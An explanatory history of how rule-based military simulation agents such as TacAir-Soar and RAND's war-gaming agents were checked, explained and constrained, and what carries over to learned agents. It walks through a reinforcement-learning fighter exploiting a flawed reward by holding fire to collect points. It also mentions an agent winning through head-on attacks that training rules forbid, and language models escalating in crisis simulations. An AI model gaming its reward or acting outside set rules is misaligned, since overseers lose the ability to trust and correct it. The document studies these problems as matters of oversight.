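# How rule-based military simulation agents were checked, explained and constrained, and what carries over to learned agents

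## What were rule-based simulation agents, and what did overseeing them mean?

Rule-based simulation agents are programs that play pilots, soldiers or commanders in military simulations by applying if-then statements that people wrote. Research groups and contractors, most of them working for the US Department of Defense, built such agents from the early 1980s into the 2000s. Some agents filled out the battlefield in training exercises. Others replaced the human teams in war games about a conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union. Trainees learn bad habits if a simulated enemy pilot fights unrealistically, and a study is worthless if nobody can explain the choices of a simulated general. Overseeing an agent therefore meant checking its rules, judging its behaviour, finding out why it had acted as it did, and keeping it within limits while it ran. Engineers now train many agents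 instead of writing rules for them, and how much of the older practice still works depends on what the written rules contributed to it.

### Why simulations needed automated forces

A military simulation can combine live forces (real equipment), virtual forces (people in simulators, such as a mock cockpit) and constructive forces (which exist only in a computer). *An Overview of Model and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (Youngblood and Pace, 1995) uses these terms to cover all American defence simulation. Computer-generated forces are simulated vehicles, people or units that a program controls, sometimes with a person's help.

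Rule-based agents were used mainly because human participants cost too much to fill a large simulation. In the mid-1990s American planners wanted simulated battlefields with about 50,000 vehicles and people, but cost limited the human participants to about 1,000, so programs had to supply the rest. Cost also limited much smaller experiments. Army helicopters seldom fly alone, but Jones, Wallace and Wessling (2004), in *An Intelligent Synthetic Wingman for Army Rotary Wing Aircraft*, point out that Army experiments often ran with a single aircraft because a second high-fidelity simulator and a person to fly it were too expensive. They were building a program to fly as the wingman. The National Research Council's *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998) lists what else the armed forces wanted to represent: infantrymen, tank platoons, air squadrons, naval battle groups, the orders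 that command posts issue, and neutral civilians.

What counts as good behaviour in such a force depends on its use. Petty (2003), in *Benefits and Consequences of Automated Learning in Computer Generated Forces Systems*, separates training from analysis. In training, the simulated forces serve as opponents or allies for people who are there to learn, and they need to follow the doctrine of the force they represent and to act in a plausibly human way. In analysis, nobody is learning. The simulation answers a question, such as whether a proposed warship design performs better than another, and the analyst changes one factor between runs and compares the outcomes. This only works if the forces do the same thing in the same circumstances, so that the analyst can trace a difference in the result to the factor that changed. (Petty adds a looser category, experimentation, for exploring ideas without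 such strict control.)

Predictability is therefore useful in analysis but a defect in training, so an agent that had passed every check for one purpose could still be wrong for the other. Petty wants repeatable, deterministic forces for analysis. The National Research Council panel, after talking to users of military simulations, asked for less predictable forces, because trainees were liable to discover the program's patterns and exploit them instead of learning to fight a believable enemy.

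### From war games to simulated pilots

Agents built for analysis came first. In 1979 the Department of Defense, dissatisfied with shallow studies of nuclear strategy, asked for a fundamentally new method. The traditional method was the war game, in which teams of people play the governments and commanders. Davis and Winnefeld (1983), in *The Rand Strategy Assessment Center*, grant that such games bring out things that calculations miss, but object that they are slow, cover one scenario at a time and cannot be reproduced, since a different person playing the president might have produced a different war. RAND, a research organisation in California, replaced the teams with programs: a Red Agent for the Soviet Union, a Blue Agent for the United States and a Scenario Agent for all other countries, with a further model to compute the results of combat. Analysts could then replace one version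 of the Soviet leadership, "Ivan 1", with another, "Ivan 2", and run the war again. Levin and Builder (1982), in *New Methods for Strategic Analysis*, say the agents were built to make the reasons for their actions explicit and reproducible, so that people could argue about them.

The first Red Agent did not live up to that. Davis (1984), in *Rand's Experience in Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Military-Political War Gaming*, explains that the program described each situation by its position on fifteen dimensions, including the location and level of the conflict. The developers had stored an action for a fairly small number of positions. In a new situation, the program found the nearest stored position and took the action attached to it. Davis, who directed the work at RAND, calls the result "essentially a black box", although it had learned nothing and its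 developers had entered every action by hand. It was presumably opaque because the nearest position depended on how the developers had scaled fifteen unlike quantities against one another, which a general would not recognise as a reason for acting. RAND's early Scenario Agent, by contrast, ran on rules in an English-like language that a user could call up and change.

In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency began work on SIMNET, a training network of simulators in which as many as 1,000 tanks and other vehicles could fight on one virtual battlefield. Its computer-generated vehicles were semi-automated forces, in which a program handled simple behaviour, such as driving in formation or engaging an enemy, and a human controller made the tactical decisions. The successor system, ModSAF, came with a library of doctrinal behaviours that the controller assigned to a vehicle or a platoon. According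 to an Army description reproduced in AIAI's *ModSAF (Modular Semi-Automated Forces)*, users will not notice that computers, rather than crews, are manoeuvring the vehicles. But the Army was describing a product it had sponsored, and the users who spoke to the National Research Council panel were much less satisfied. The forces also needed constant attention. The program could not work out where an attack might come from or how vehicles could cover one another, so the controller had to place them when a unit took up a defensive position on a hill. Controllers needed about six months of training, and a busy engagement could overwhelm even experienced ones.

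Agents built on cognitive architectures were meant to take over those decisions. A cognitive architecture is a fixed program that models how a mind selects and applies knowledge, and developers make an agent by supplying that knowledge. The best-known military example is TacAir-Soar, a simulated pilot built on the architecture Soar. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) reports that TacAir-Soar could execute most of the US military's fixed-wing missions and that it flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft in a 48-hour exercise in 1997.

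### How TacAir-Soar chose an action

All of TacAir-Soar's knowledge about flying and fighting took the form of production rules. A production rule is an if-then statement that acts when its conditions match the agent's current picture of the situation, which Soar keeps in a store called working memory. The picture includes readings from the simulated cockpit, conclusions that other rules have drawn from them, and the agent's current goals. In plain English, a simplified rule might run:

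> If the mission is to defend an airfield, and radar shows an aircraft heading for that airfield, and the aircraft is identified as hostile, then propose intercepting it.

Suppose a contact appears on the simulated radar 80 kilometres away, heading for the airfield. The radar gives its position, speed and heading, but not its identity. Only two of the rule's three conditions hold, so it does nothing. Another rule, which matches any unidentified contact, proposes trying to identify it. Once the answer "hostile" enters working memory, the first rule matches and proposes "intercept", with that aircraft as the target. Soar calls a named goal or action like this an operator.

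A different rule still proposes that the agent continue its patrol instead. In Soar, all the rules that match act in parallel, and some of them contribute preferences, which are statements about the worth of the proposed operators. One such rule might be that if an approaching aircraft meets the mission's criteria for engagement, intercepting it is better than patrolling. Soar's built-in decision procedure, which is the same for every agent, then combines the preferences and selects "intercept".

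An interception takes more than one command, so selecting the operator does not yet move the aircraft. Soar registers an impasse and sets up a subgoal, where rules propose smaller operators. It does the same when the preferences fail to settle a choice. In the system Jones and colleagues describe, "intercept an aircraft" breaks down into "achieve proximity", "search" and "employ weapons". With the contact 80 kilometres away, the agent would have to achieve proximity first, and that operator breaks down further. In a 1995 version, one chain ran six levels deep: execute the mission, intercept, use a missile, reach a position from which the missile can hit, gain sideways distance from the opponent's line of flight, turn. Only the last sent a command to the simulated aircraft.

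Meanwhile, the rules at every level continue to test the situation. When the aircraft has gained enough sideways distance, a rule ends that operator, while the larger ones above it stay active. If the opponent is destroyed or driven off, the whole interception ends and Soar discards everything beneath it. This let the agent keep to its purpose to some extent without committing to a detailed plan, which the opponent's next turn would have spoiled.

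Some of the developers later built a similar helicopter agent, Helo-Soar. Jones, Wallace and Wessling sort its rules into ones that maintain the network of goals, ones that interpret the situation and ones that carry out actions. When a new radar contact appears, an interpretation rule combines it with the friendly and enemy positions already in working memory and adds a threat. Further rules work out the geometry between the threat and the helicopter, and the result may activate a new goal, such as evading or attacking. The steps between the radar reading and the turn are the valuable ones for anyone overseeing the agent, because they leave an entry named "threat" in working memory that a person can look up while the agent is running.

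TacAir-Soar had about 1,700 rules and 200 operators in 1995. By the time of the 1999 article, it had more than 5,200 rules, about 450 operators and 130 goals, or roughly a dozen rules per operator. Soar can form new rules from its own problem-solving, but developers of combat agents generally left this learning switched off, so people wrote nearly all of the added rules.

### What a person sees on opening an agent

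The rules in TacAir-Soar describe things a pilot would recognize, such as radar contacts, missiles and wingmen, though reading them takes training because they are written in a programming language. A reader who wants to know when the agent will intercept can search for every rule that proposes "intercept" and examine its conditions. This is a real advantage, but a limited one, because reading a single rule is not enough. The example rule above requires a hostile identification, but the agent could still intercept without one if any of the other 5,200 rules proposes the same operator without that condition. Davis had already complained at RAND about rule languages in which each line was clear but the program as a whole was hard to understand.

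A learned policy is a mapping from situations to actions acquired by training. It is usually stored in the weights of a neural network, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A small network for steering an aircraft might have twenty inputs for the cockpit readings, two intermediate layers of 64 units and five outputs for the controls. It would then have 5,829 adjustable numbers, close to the number of rules in TacAir-Soar. A person who opens the file sees only decimals, none of them labelled "hostile" or "intercept". If the network computes anything like a threat, it does so in a pattern of values that a researcher has to discover by experiment. Once training has stopped, the same inputs give the same outputs, so such a network can meet one of Petty's demands for analysis, repeatability, but it contains no readable statement to which an analyst could trace an effect.

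Much of a language-model agent is plain English. The developer writes instructions for the model, which may include the rules of engagement (the conditions under which a force may attack). A surrounding program describes the situation to the model in text and converts the reply into commands, and a log records the whole exchange. All of this is easier to read than Soar's notation, but the model itself has billions of weights, as unlabelled as those of the small network. The instruction "do not fire before positive identification" works differently from the similar-looking condition in the production rule. That rule cannot act unless its condition matches. The instruction is one more input to the weights, which determine its effect on behaviour, so the same sentence can have a different effect on a different model.

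### Verification, validation and accreditation

By the mid-1990s the Department of Defense had settled on three terms for establishing that a simulation could be trusted. Youngblood and Pace recall that for years before then there had been many, sometimes contradictory, definitions. The department's wording comes from a January 1994 directive and applies to models of radars and supply lines as well as models of pilots.

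Verification determines whether the implementation accurately represents the developer's description and specifications. For example, if the specification for a simulated pilot rules out firing on an unidentified aircraft, verification includes searching the rule base for any rule that would allow it. This search doesn't require knowing how real pilots behave.

Validation determines how accurately the model represents the real world "from the perspective of the model's intended uses". TacAir-Soar, for example, could react much faster than a human pilot because it had no eyes to move across the dials and no knobs to turn, so its developers deliberately slowed some of its responses. The faster reactions would have won more fights and might not have broken any specification, but they were wrong because they would have given trainees an opponent that no air force can field. RAND applied the same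 standard to its simulated governments. Davis and Winnefeld say one of their system's most important features is that the Red Agent could act on a mistaken model of the United States, as a real Soviet leadership might.

Accreditation is the official certification that a model is acceptable for a specific purpose. A navy might accredit a simulated pilot for practising long-range radar intercepts but refuse to accredit the same program for a study of which missile to buy. According to Youngblood and Pace, the decision also takes into account the input data and the people who will run the model.

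The first two terms rest on a distinction between two kinds of error. A specification error is a mistake in what the developers set out to build. Suppose an expert pilot describing an interception forgets to mention breaking it off when fuel runs low. The programmer writes exactly what the expert described, and the agent chases its target until its tanks are empty. An implementation error is a mistake in turning a correct description into code. Suppose the expert did mention fuel, but the programmer typed "greater than" instead of "less than", so the agent turns for home with full tanks. Someone watching the simulation would see only that the agent handles fuel wrongly in either case. The two errors need different remedies, because comparing the code with the specification can't reveal what the specification lacks.

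The Navy procedure that Youngblood and Pace helped to design therefore checks each step separately. Reviewers first ask whether the conceptual model, meaning the assumptions and algorithms behind the simulation, represents its subject reasonably well. They then compare the design with the conceptual model, the code with the design, and the behaviour of the finished simulation with that of what it represents. The first review should come before the developers commit to further work, because the lack of an adequate conceptual model had been a major cause of past failures. Even with these checks, Youngblood and Pace write, verification and validation are never complete or perfect.

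Written rules narrow the gap between specification and implementation, and sometimes nearly close it. *Knowledge engineering for Rand Strategy Assessment Center military command level models* (Schwabe, 1985) describes command models that consist largely of rules that people can read and computers can run. This removes a translation step in which many errors could be introduced. But where the rule is its own specification, there is no separate specification to check it against, so experts have to judge whether the rule is right.

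The developers of a learned policy, by contrast, specify an objective and the situations or examples to train on, and write the code that trains it. They can get the objective wrong, which is a specification error, or the training code can contain a bug, which is an implementation error. But the policy may also misbehave when the objective was sensible and the code had no bug, because training can produce weights that score well in the situations it covered but make the policy behave badly elsewhere. Code verification of the kind the Navy prescribed can check the training program but can't establish what the weights will do, because nobody wrote a design for them.

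## Why was learning left out, and how did it come in?

Soar, the architecture TacAir-Soar ran on, could learn through a mechanism called chunking. When an agent works something out in a subgoal, chunking adds a production rule whose conditions are the features of the situation that the result depended on, and whose action is the result. Suppose an opponent turns, and a simulated pilot works out in a subgoal that its short-range missile can no longer reach and that it should use a longer-range one. The next time the same geometry comes up, the new rule proposes the longer-range missile without a subgoal. Learned rules have the same form as the rules people write.

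### Turning learning off

The developers at first counted on learning. *Intelligent Automated Agents for Flight Training Simulators* (Jones, Tambe and colleagues, 1993) lists learning from experience among the abilities a simulated pilot must have, and criticizes ordinary expert systems (programs that apply a fixed set of an expert's rules) for ignoring it. The developers hoped that learning would improve the agents with practice and give some insight into how human pilots pick up tactics. But in the 1999 article on TacAir-Soar, Jones and colleagues report that they had disabled learning. Doing so improved performance by about 10 percent, and learning offered little benefit to a program meant to behave like an expert from the start.

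Performance here presumably means computing speed, which the project badly needed. Jones and Laird (1997), in *Constraints on the Design of a High-Level Model of Cognition*, expected TacAir-Soar to control more than 200 aircraft at once in that year's exercise, and a more efficient program would need fewer computers. They had already moved the geometric calculations for radar contacts from the rules into faster conventional code. They had also made the agent grade how much attention each contact deserved, so that the program could skip calculations about unimportant ones.

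The remark about expert behaviour makes sense because TacAir-Soar stood in for pilots who had finished their training. Jones and Laird assumed that such pilots had long since rehearsed routines like reading a radar display. Simulating a trainee who improved during an exercise would have been a different task.

Neither of the developers' reasons concerns keeping the agent under control, although an agent that learned in flight would have added rules that reviewers had not checked. An earlier version had even used a form of chunking to help the people overseeing it. It stored changes in the situation during a mission so that it could answer questions about its decisions afterwards.

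### Tactics taught by example

While the Soar group wrote rules, a team at Hughes Research Laboratories looked for a faster way to get tactics out of an expert. *Cooperative Autonomous Agents Testbed* (Harmon, Payton and colleagues, 1993) describes a tool that let a tactics expert teach a simulated fighter. The expert watched a fight on a map display. When the fighter should have done something else, the expert stopped the simulation and chose an action, such as "pursue", "avoid" or "go home". The tool stored this choice as a case, with measurements of the situation at that moment. From then on, the fighter compared its situation with all the stored cases and took the action attached to the nearest one.

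In the report's example, the expert first sees an enemy 25 nautical miles away, straight ahead, and enters "go home". At 15 miles, the expert enters "pursue". The fighter will now turn for home whenever an enemy straight ahead is more than 20 miles away, and pursue when it is closer, because 20 is halfway between the two cases. The expert did not choose that threshold, and has to add more cases to move it to 18 miles. Added cases can also have side effects. When the expert in the example adds two cases for "avoid", with the enemy off to one side, the fighter also starts avoiding in some situations where it would previously have gone home, and the expert has to enter two more cases to restore "go home" there.

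RAND's opaque first Red Agent had worked in the same way, with fifteen measurements where the Hughes fighter used up to 36. Harmon and colleagues concede that nobody can view a 36-dimensional space, but they see no problem for the expert, who works only with the map. The map is enough for the expert to teach the fighter. But although the cases themselves are easy to read, someone who later wants to know what the fighter will do in a situation nobody entered is not much better off than a user of the Red Agent.

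The method was quick. The team captured more than 80 cases and estimated an average of about five hours per set of tactics, a figure pushed up by the very slow first set. They then flew their taught fighter against an early hand-written Soar pilot, before either group had seen the other's agent. The Soar pilot could recognise an enemy as hostile only if the enemy made the partial turn that pilots usually make after firing a missile. When the Hughes fighter kept coming straight on, the Soar pilot also flew straight on until a missile hit it. In other fights the Soar pilot fired first and then turned away as soon as the enemy fired, which broke the radar contact that its own missile needed. Most of these faults came from missing rules, and the Soar developers got the list so that they could write them.

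Harmon and colleagues had considered recording experts in realistic fights and learning from the recordings, which would have been even easier. They rejected this method because a recording cannot show what the expert would have done if the details had been slightly different.

### Rules learned by watching

Others tried learning all the same. *Learning by Observation in a Complex Domain*, by van Lent and Laird, describes in detail a 1992 experiment by Sammut and colleagues. A person flew a simulated Cessna along one fixed route 30 times while the computer logged the instruments and controls about 20 times a second. A learning program then built decision trees, branching series of yes-or-no tests, to predict each control setting from the instruments. This is behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. It failed at first because the same instrument reading calls for different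 actions during take-off and landing. After the researchers split the flight into seven stages, with one tree per stage for each of the four controls, the 28 trees flew the whole route and landed. They flew more smoothly than the person had, since the person's small corrections averaged out, but they could fly only that route in that aircraft.

Van Lent and Laird wanted something more general and built Observo-Soar, which learned production rules. It ran alongside an expert who announced each change of goal. When the expert switched to a goal that Observo-Soar's own rules did not select, the system added a rule to propose that goal. It used the most recent changes in the sensor readings as the rule's conditions, assuming that they had probably prompted the expert. It learned when to drop a goal in the same way. It learned exactly the right three conditions for ending take-off: the aircraft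 had achieved its heading, altitude and speed.

In a test on a simple patrol, Observo-Soar learned nine rules. Its developers judged eight to be reasonable versions of the expert's knowledge. The ninth, for starting the take-off, had many needless conditions because nearly every reading is new when a simulation starts. The result is encouraging, but the expert was TacAir-Soar, which was easier to observe than a human pilot because it already consisted of rules, output its goals, and described the world in the same vocabulary as Observo-Soar.

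One rule learned by Observo-Soar shows why readable rules were useful. The expert moved on to the next leg of the patrol when within 3,000 metres of a certain point. In the flight Observo-Soar learned from, the reading at that moment was 2,987 metres, so the learned rule required a distance of exactly 2,987 metres. After a second flight, the rule accepted either of two exact distances. Anyone who reads the rule can see the error. A neural network might learn the same sort of coincidence, but it would have no readable line containing the number 2,987.

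The rules were legible partly because a knowledge engineer still had to define and name features such as "altitude achieved" before any learning could start. A learner that starts from raw numbers does not have these named features. Learning could also fail in crowded situations. Könik and Laird's *Hierarchical Procedural Knowledge Learning Through Observation using Inductive Logic Programming* reports that the simple algorithm used by KnoMic, the successor to Observo-Soar, would have had difficulty with several objects of the same kind. This matters in air combat, where two enemy aircraft may be on the radar when the expert turns, and the learner has to work out which one prompted the turn.

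### The case for learned forces

The plainest argument for learning was cost. *Learning Hierarchical Performance Knowledge by Observation* (van Lent and Laird, 1999) describes extracting and encoding human experts' knowledge as the most expensive part of building such agents. The early version of TacAir-Soar alone took a team about two years, although that included learning the subject and building the tools.

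Written behaviour was also predictable, so trainees could exploit it. An instructor can compensate by steering the opponents by hand, but automation was supposed to replace human controllers. Teng, Tan and Teow make two of these complaints in *Adaptive computer-generated forces for simulator-based training*: forces driven by doctrine require someone to model complex expert knowledge, and they cannot adapt to a trainee's progress in real time. They instead used a neural network that learned air-combat manoeuvres bit by bit. At the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory, Koopmanschap, Hoogendoorn and Roessingh (2015) also applied machine learning to simulated air combat. Their methods included neuroevolution, which improves neural networks by varying them and keeping the better ones.

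An opponent that adapts to its trainee suits training better than analysis. It also complicates accreditation, because an official approves the agent as it was on a certain day, and it keeps changing afterward. Many developers avoid this problem by finishing the agent's training and then freezing its weights, but a trainee who faces the frozen agent often enough may discover its habits too.

### Two ways to train a fighter

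For example, a neural network can fly a simulated fighter in a close-range duel. Ten times a second, it receives a list of numbers called observations: the fighter's own speed, height and attitude, the distance to the opponent, the angle between the fighter's nose and the opponent, and the opponent's heading and speed. The network returns actions, which are settings for the stick, rudder and throttle.

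Imitation learning requires recordings of a good pilot. Each recorded moment pairs the observations with what the pilot did, and training adjusts the weights until the network gives a high probability to the pilot's choice. If the pilot broke left in 90 out of 100 similar moments, a well-trained network will give "left" a probability of about 0.9. This procedure gives the network no information about the purpose of the turn. Hughes's objection also applies more strongly here. A small error takes the fighter slightly off any path a pilot flew, where the recordings are a poorer guide, so the next error is likely to be larger.

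Reinforcement learning needs no pilot to copy. The developers write a reward, a formula that scores what happens, and the network starts by moving the controls more or less at random. Suppose it gets 1 point for shooting the opponent down, loses 1 for being shot down, and gets 0.01 for every second it spends behind the opponent within gun range. The small bonus is needed because an untrained network would hardly ever score a hit by luck, and so would have almost nothing to learn from. After each batch of duels, the training algorithm compares the points that followed each action with the points it had predicted for that situation. It then raises the probability of actions that did better than predicted and lowers the probability of the others. Over millions of duels, often against copies of itself, the network can learn to fly very well.

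This reward contains a mistake. A duel ends when one aircraft goes down, so a quick kill earns little more than 1 point. In a duel limited to five minutes, a fighter that sits behind its opponent for 200 seconds and never fires earns 2. Training may well produce this behaviour. The developers could cut the bonus to 0.001 per second, so that even the full 300 seconds would earn only 0.3. But they first have to notice the behaviour, and they can't do that by reading the fighter's rules, because no readable rule makes it hold its fire.

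### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In August 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, matched learned agents against a human pilot in public. Eight teams had spent about a year preparing for the AlphaDogfight Trials, which the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University ran online. One was SoarTech, a company founded by developers of Soar. On the first day the agents fought opponents programmed by the laboratory, and on the second they fought one another. On the third day the best four met in a knockout, and the winner then faced an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot. All the fights were between two simulated F-16s at close range, with guns only.

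Heron Systems, a small American company, won the knockout with an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The agent then beat the pilot 5–0.

The conditions favoured the software. It received the opponent's exact position from the simulator, while the pilot had to track the other aircraft through a virtual-reality headset. Heron's agent was also very good at shooting head-on as the two aircraft closed, an attack that Air Force training rules forbid because of the collision risk. The score is strong evidence that a learned policy could win this game, which no hand-written agent had come close to doing in public, but not that the same agent would make a good training opponent. An opponent that wins by forbidden head-on passes has the same fault as a TacAir-Soar pilot whose reactions are left at full speed. DARPA was interested in real aircraft, and learned agents from the same programme later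 flew a modified F-16 with safety pilots monitoring them.

### What was in use by 2025 and 2026

Going by public accounts, learned agents are used much less in everyday military simulation than the 2020 result might lead one to expect. Simulations in regular service still rely largely on behaviour written by hand. In AFSIM, a simulation framework that the US Air Force supplies to other agencies and contractors for analysis, users script what the simulated pilots and commanders do, often as behaviour trees. A behaviour tree is a branching list of conditions and actions that the program runs through repeatedly to pick the next action. Most learned fighter agents are still research prototypes, which their developers test in a simulator of their own choosing.

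Language models have come in by a different route, mostly playing commanders and governments, as RAND's agents once did. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models play all eight countries in an invented international crisis. All five models they tested tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict. In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a tournament of simulated nuclear crises between three newer models, which wrote out their reasoning as they played. Both studies were experiments on the models, and nobody was using the results to train officers or plan a war.

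Defence organisations have also begun to pay for such systems. In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit gave Scale AI a prototype contract for Thunderforge, which combines language models with simulation to help staff at American commands in Europe and the Pacific draft and test plans. The Applied Physics Laboratory planned to open a war-gaming centre called GenWar in 2026, where language models would let players query and direct AFSIM in ordinary English, and could also play some of the roles. Thunderforge was intended for working headquarters, so it was closer to fielding than any of the experiments, but a prototype contract is still some way from official accreditation for a stated use.

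In some of this work, the language model writes the agent's instructions and has no further influence on what the agent does. COA-GPT, a system from the US Army's research laboratory, takes a description of the mission and the terrain and returns a plan as a short list of commands, such as an order for a tank unit to move to specific coordinates and attack. A commander can read the plan and ask for changes in plain English before running it in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. A model can write a behaviour tree in the same way, and the simulation then runs the tree.

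Unlike a language model that chooses each action during the run, a finished script stays the same from one run to the next. A reviewer can search it for a branch that allows firing on an unidentified aircraft, as with a hand-written rule base. (Researchers have also extracted decision trees from trained networks, but such a tree may only approximate the network that still controls the aircraft.) However, the reviewer no longer has an expert author who can explain what a rule was for. A language model will also give an explanation when asked, but that explanation may have little to do with how the model came to write the script.

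## How did expert knowledge get into the rules, and how readable was the result?

The people who wrote the rules were usually programmers who had never flown a fighter or led a tank platoon. They got the knowledge by reading manuals and interviewing practitioners, known in the field as subject-matter experts. They then wrote some rules, showed the experts the resulting agent, revised the rules in response to the experts' criticism, and repeated the process. TacAir-Soar had been in development for six years by the time it flew in Air Force training exercises in 1998.

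### From interview to rule

For an early version of TacAir-Soar, Jones and colleagues interviewed former pilots and radar intercept officers, who operate a fighter's radar. They began with a training exercise in which the enemy flies straight and level. The pilot approaches some distance to the side of the target's flight path and fires a long-range missile, then a medium-range one in case the first misses. Finally, the pilot turns in behind the target for a short-range shot.

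Jones and colleagues encoded the reason for this last habit rather than a rule specifying the stage of the interception and the distance. The fighter needs room to turn in behind the target if both earlier missiles miss. An agent given this reason can keep a sensible distance in situations the developers didn't list. It is also easier to update. If the aircraft gets a longer-range radar, the developers change only the knowledge about radar, and the tactics adjust.

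This makes the agent harder to review, because the tactic no longer appears in any single rule. Jones and colleagues expected new low-level knowledge, such as a better understanding of the radar's limits, to interact with the existing knowledge and change the agent's behaviour in subtle or possibly dramatic ways. They counted this as an advantage, but it means a reviewer who has approved the agent's tactics can't assume they stay the same after somebody edits the radar rules.

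Interviews also left gaps, and the developers filled some by guessing. They gave TacAir-Soar responses that seemed obvious to them but that pilots said were wrong. They also took a shortcut in how the agents identified enemy aircraft, which made the simulated pilots commit to an attack too quickly, and the experts noticed. Reading the rule that starts an attack would probably not have exposed this mistake. The simplified airfield rule, for example, would still include the condition that the aircraft is hostile, but that condition would become true too early.

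Some faults appeared only when experts saw the agents up close. In *Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises*, Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison describe agents that flew more than 200 sorties in five days alongside F-16 pilots in high-quality simulators. The agents held formation well, but they corrected their course in jerks, which more casual observers had not noticed.

Experts could also be wrong about their own work. Wallace (2009), in *Behavior Bounding*, finds that interviews are good enough for working out how a task divides into goals and subgoals, but that errors are common in the finer details. The expert has to describe the task instead of doing it, and the engineer has to understand the subject well enough to translate the description. Davis (1992), in *Generalizing Concepts and Methods of Verification, Validation, and Accreditation*, adds that experts have only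 a limited understanding of their own thinking. An officer may tell an interviewer that they weigh their options carefully, but fall back on the simplest habits when tired and short of time. An agent that follows the interview faithfully can therefore behave unlike the officer.

### Modelling a war nobody had fought

RAND had a more basic problem. In *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games*, Davis, Bankes and Kahan (1986) point out that no real experts could supply tested rules for a war between the superpowers, because nobody had ever fought one. RAND's analysts began instead by inventing a character. To create a new "Ivan", an analyst wrote a short essay on the Soviet leadership's view of the world, its strategy and its temperament. The analyst then filled in a checklist covering matters such as willingness to use nuclear weapons, and sketched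 decision trees for a few crucial moments, such as planning an invasion of Europe.

The analyst wrote the rules only after that. A simple rule treated NATO mobilisation as warning of a conventional war in Europe. Others combined many such details into a few broad judgements about how the war was going, what the prospects were and how great the risks were, and the decision to escalate depended mainly on these judgements. If the analyst had to keep rethinking the character while writing the rules, the essay had not been good enough. Each prototype model was about 4,000 lines long.

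Experts came in later, mostly for spot checks. Davis thought it more efficient for an analyst who knew the subject to build a model and then discuss it with experts than for an interviewing specialist to extract the rules from them. The 1986 prototypes had not yet been thoroughly scrutinized. RAND had shown them in briefings and demonstrations, and had held small seminar games in which people with long experience of policy or war gaming talked through similar crises. Davis and colleagues concluded that the models went far towards capturing the issues these people cared about, but admitted that this judgement was subjective. With no real war to compare the models with, much of the case for them had to rest on people reading the logic and finding it plausible, so its readability mattered a great deal.

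### RAND-ABEL and its tables

RAND's early Scenario Agent was written in an English-like language called ROSIE. One rule treated a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz as an indirectly serious threat to any country that depended on the strait economically. Shapiro, Hall and colleagues warn in *The RAND-ABEL Programming Language* (1985) that such rules look readable, but that a person's understanding of a rule may differ from the computer's logic in subtle and important ways. The rules were also so wordy that analysts could hardly tell whether they covered every case. The agent's main function took ten minutes to run in ROSIE, compared with less than half a second in the first version of RAND-ABEL, the language RAND developed to replace it.

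RAND-ABEL's designers avoided calling the language English-like, although people often describe it that way. They wanted someone who knew the subject to be able to read a program without knowing the language, but anyone writing one had to learn the syntax and could not rely on English grammar. Subject experts could read the programs at least some of the time. During demonstrations, military officers stopped the program, looked at an agent's logic, understood it and recommended changes.

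A more systematic review went less well. When Davis checked models written as long series of if-then-else statements, he found that the individual lines were clear but the whole was obscure, and that important cases had been left out. The designers responded with decision tables, which put each case on its own line. A decision that depends on three factors with two possible values each has eight cases. These take up most of a page as nested if-then-else statements but only eight lines as a table, and a missing case leaves the table one line short.

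The table below paraphrases, in plain words, part of a table that Davis and colleagues print for a particular Ivan. It covers the point in the war where one or both sides have used a few nuclear weapons in Europe, mainly as a demonstration. If all the plans that follow the first choice fail in the program's simulations, the program moves on to the fallback.

| Main theatre | Other theatres | Prospects | Risks | First choice | Fallback |
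|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| goals met | any | any | any | end the war | none listed |
| progress | good | good | low | no further escalation | general use of tactical nuclear weapons in Europe |
| progress | marginal | good | low | no further escalation | general use of tactical nuclear weapons in Europe |
| progress | good | good | marginal | no further escalation | general use of tactical nuclear weapons in Europe |
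| progress | marginal | good | marginal | no further escalation | general use of tactical nuclear weapons in Europe |

An officer who has never written a program can argue with these lines. For example, they have the Soviet leadership treat low and marginal risks the same, and an officer might well object to that.

Even a table has conventions that the reader needs to know. A RAND-ABEL decision table stops at the first line that matches. Shapiro and colleagues print an earlier version of this table that lists the first choice and the fallback on separate lines with identical conditions, with no column to distinguish them. As printed, four of its nine lines could never take effect. The designers had presumably simplified the example, but an officer who knew only the subject would have thought all nine could apply.

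Tables also grow quickly. One RAND table set how long each country needed to reach a decision, based on about 12 factors. Even 12 factors with only two values each would give 4,096 combinations, and the printed table is not meant to cover them all.

Shapiro and colleagues report that tables made programs easy for even casual users to understand, and that people without programming experience could read them. The designers had also wanted the programs to be transparent, but they did not achieve this. Parts of the agents still looked too much like computer programs, with nested conditions, loops and pages of declarations, and the designers suspected that agents this complex might not have a much simpler description. The language was also harder to learn than they had hoped. *An Analyst's Primer for the RAND/ABEL Programming Language* (Davis, 1990) offers exercises to help analysts read and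 modify the logic, but it is meant for analysts who already have modest programming skills, a narrower group than the officers at the demonstrations.

### Combat instruction sets and links to doctrine

In the Close Combat Tactical Trainer, developed in the 1990s, the US Army kept the text for military readers separate from the program. The trainer was a network of simulators for the crews of tanks and other armoured vehicles. Its computer-generated units followed combat instruction sets, which were structured English descriptions of how a unit carries out a task such as a road march. Each set covered what starts and ends the task, what the unit does at each step, and how it reacts to events such as enemy fire. The writers worked from Army training manuals and recorded which passages they had used. Military experts reviewed the descriptions, and programmers turned them into code.

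This procedure let an officer correct a platoon's formation before anyone had programmed it, and the officer did not have to learn a programming language. But it brought back the translation step that RAND's executable rules had removed, so somebody also had to run each behaviour and compare it with the description the officer had approved. (Doctrine does not always settle what a finished agent does, either: Full Spectrum Command, an Army training game, departed from it in places.)

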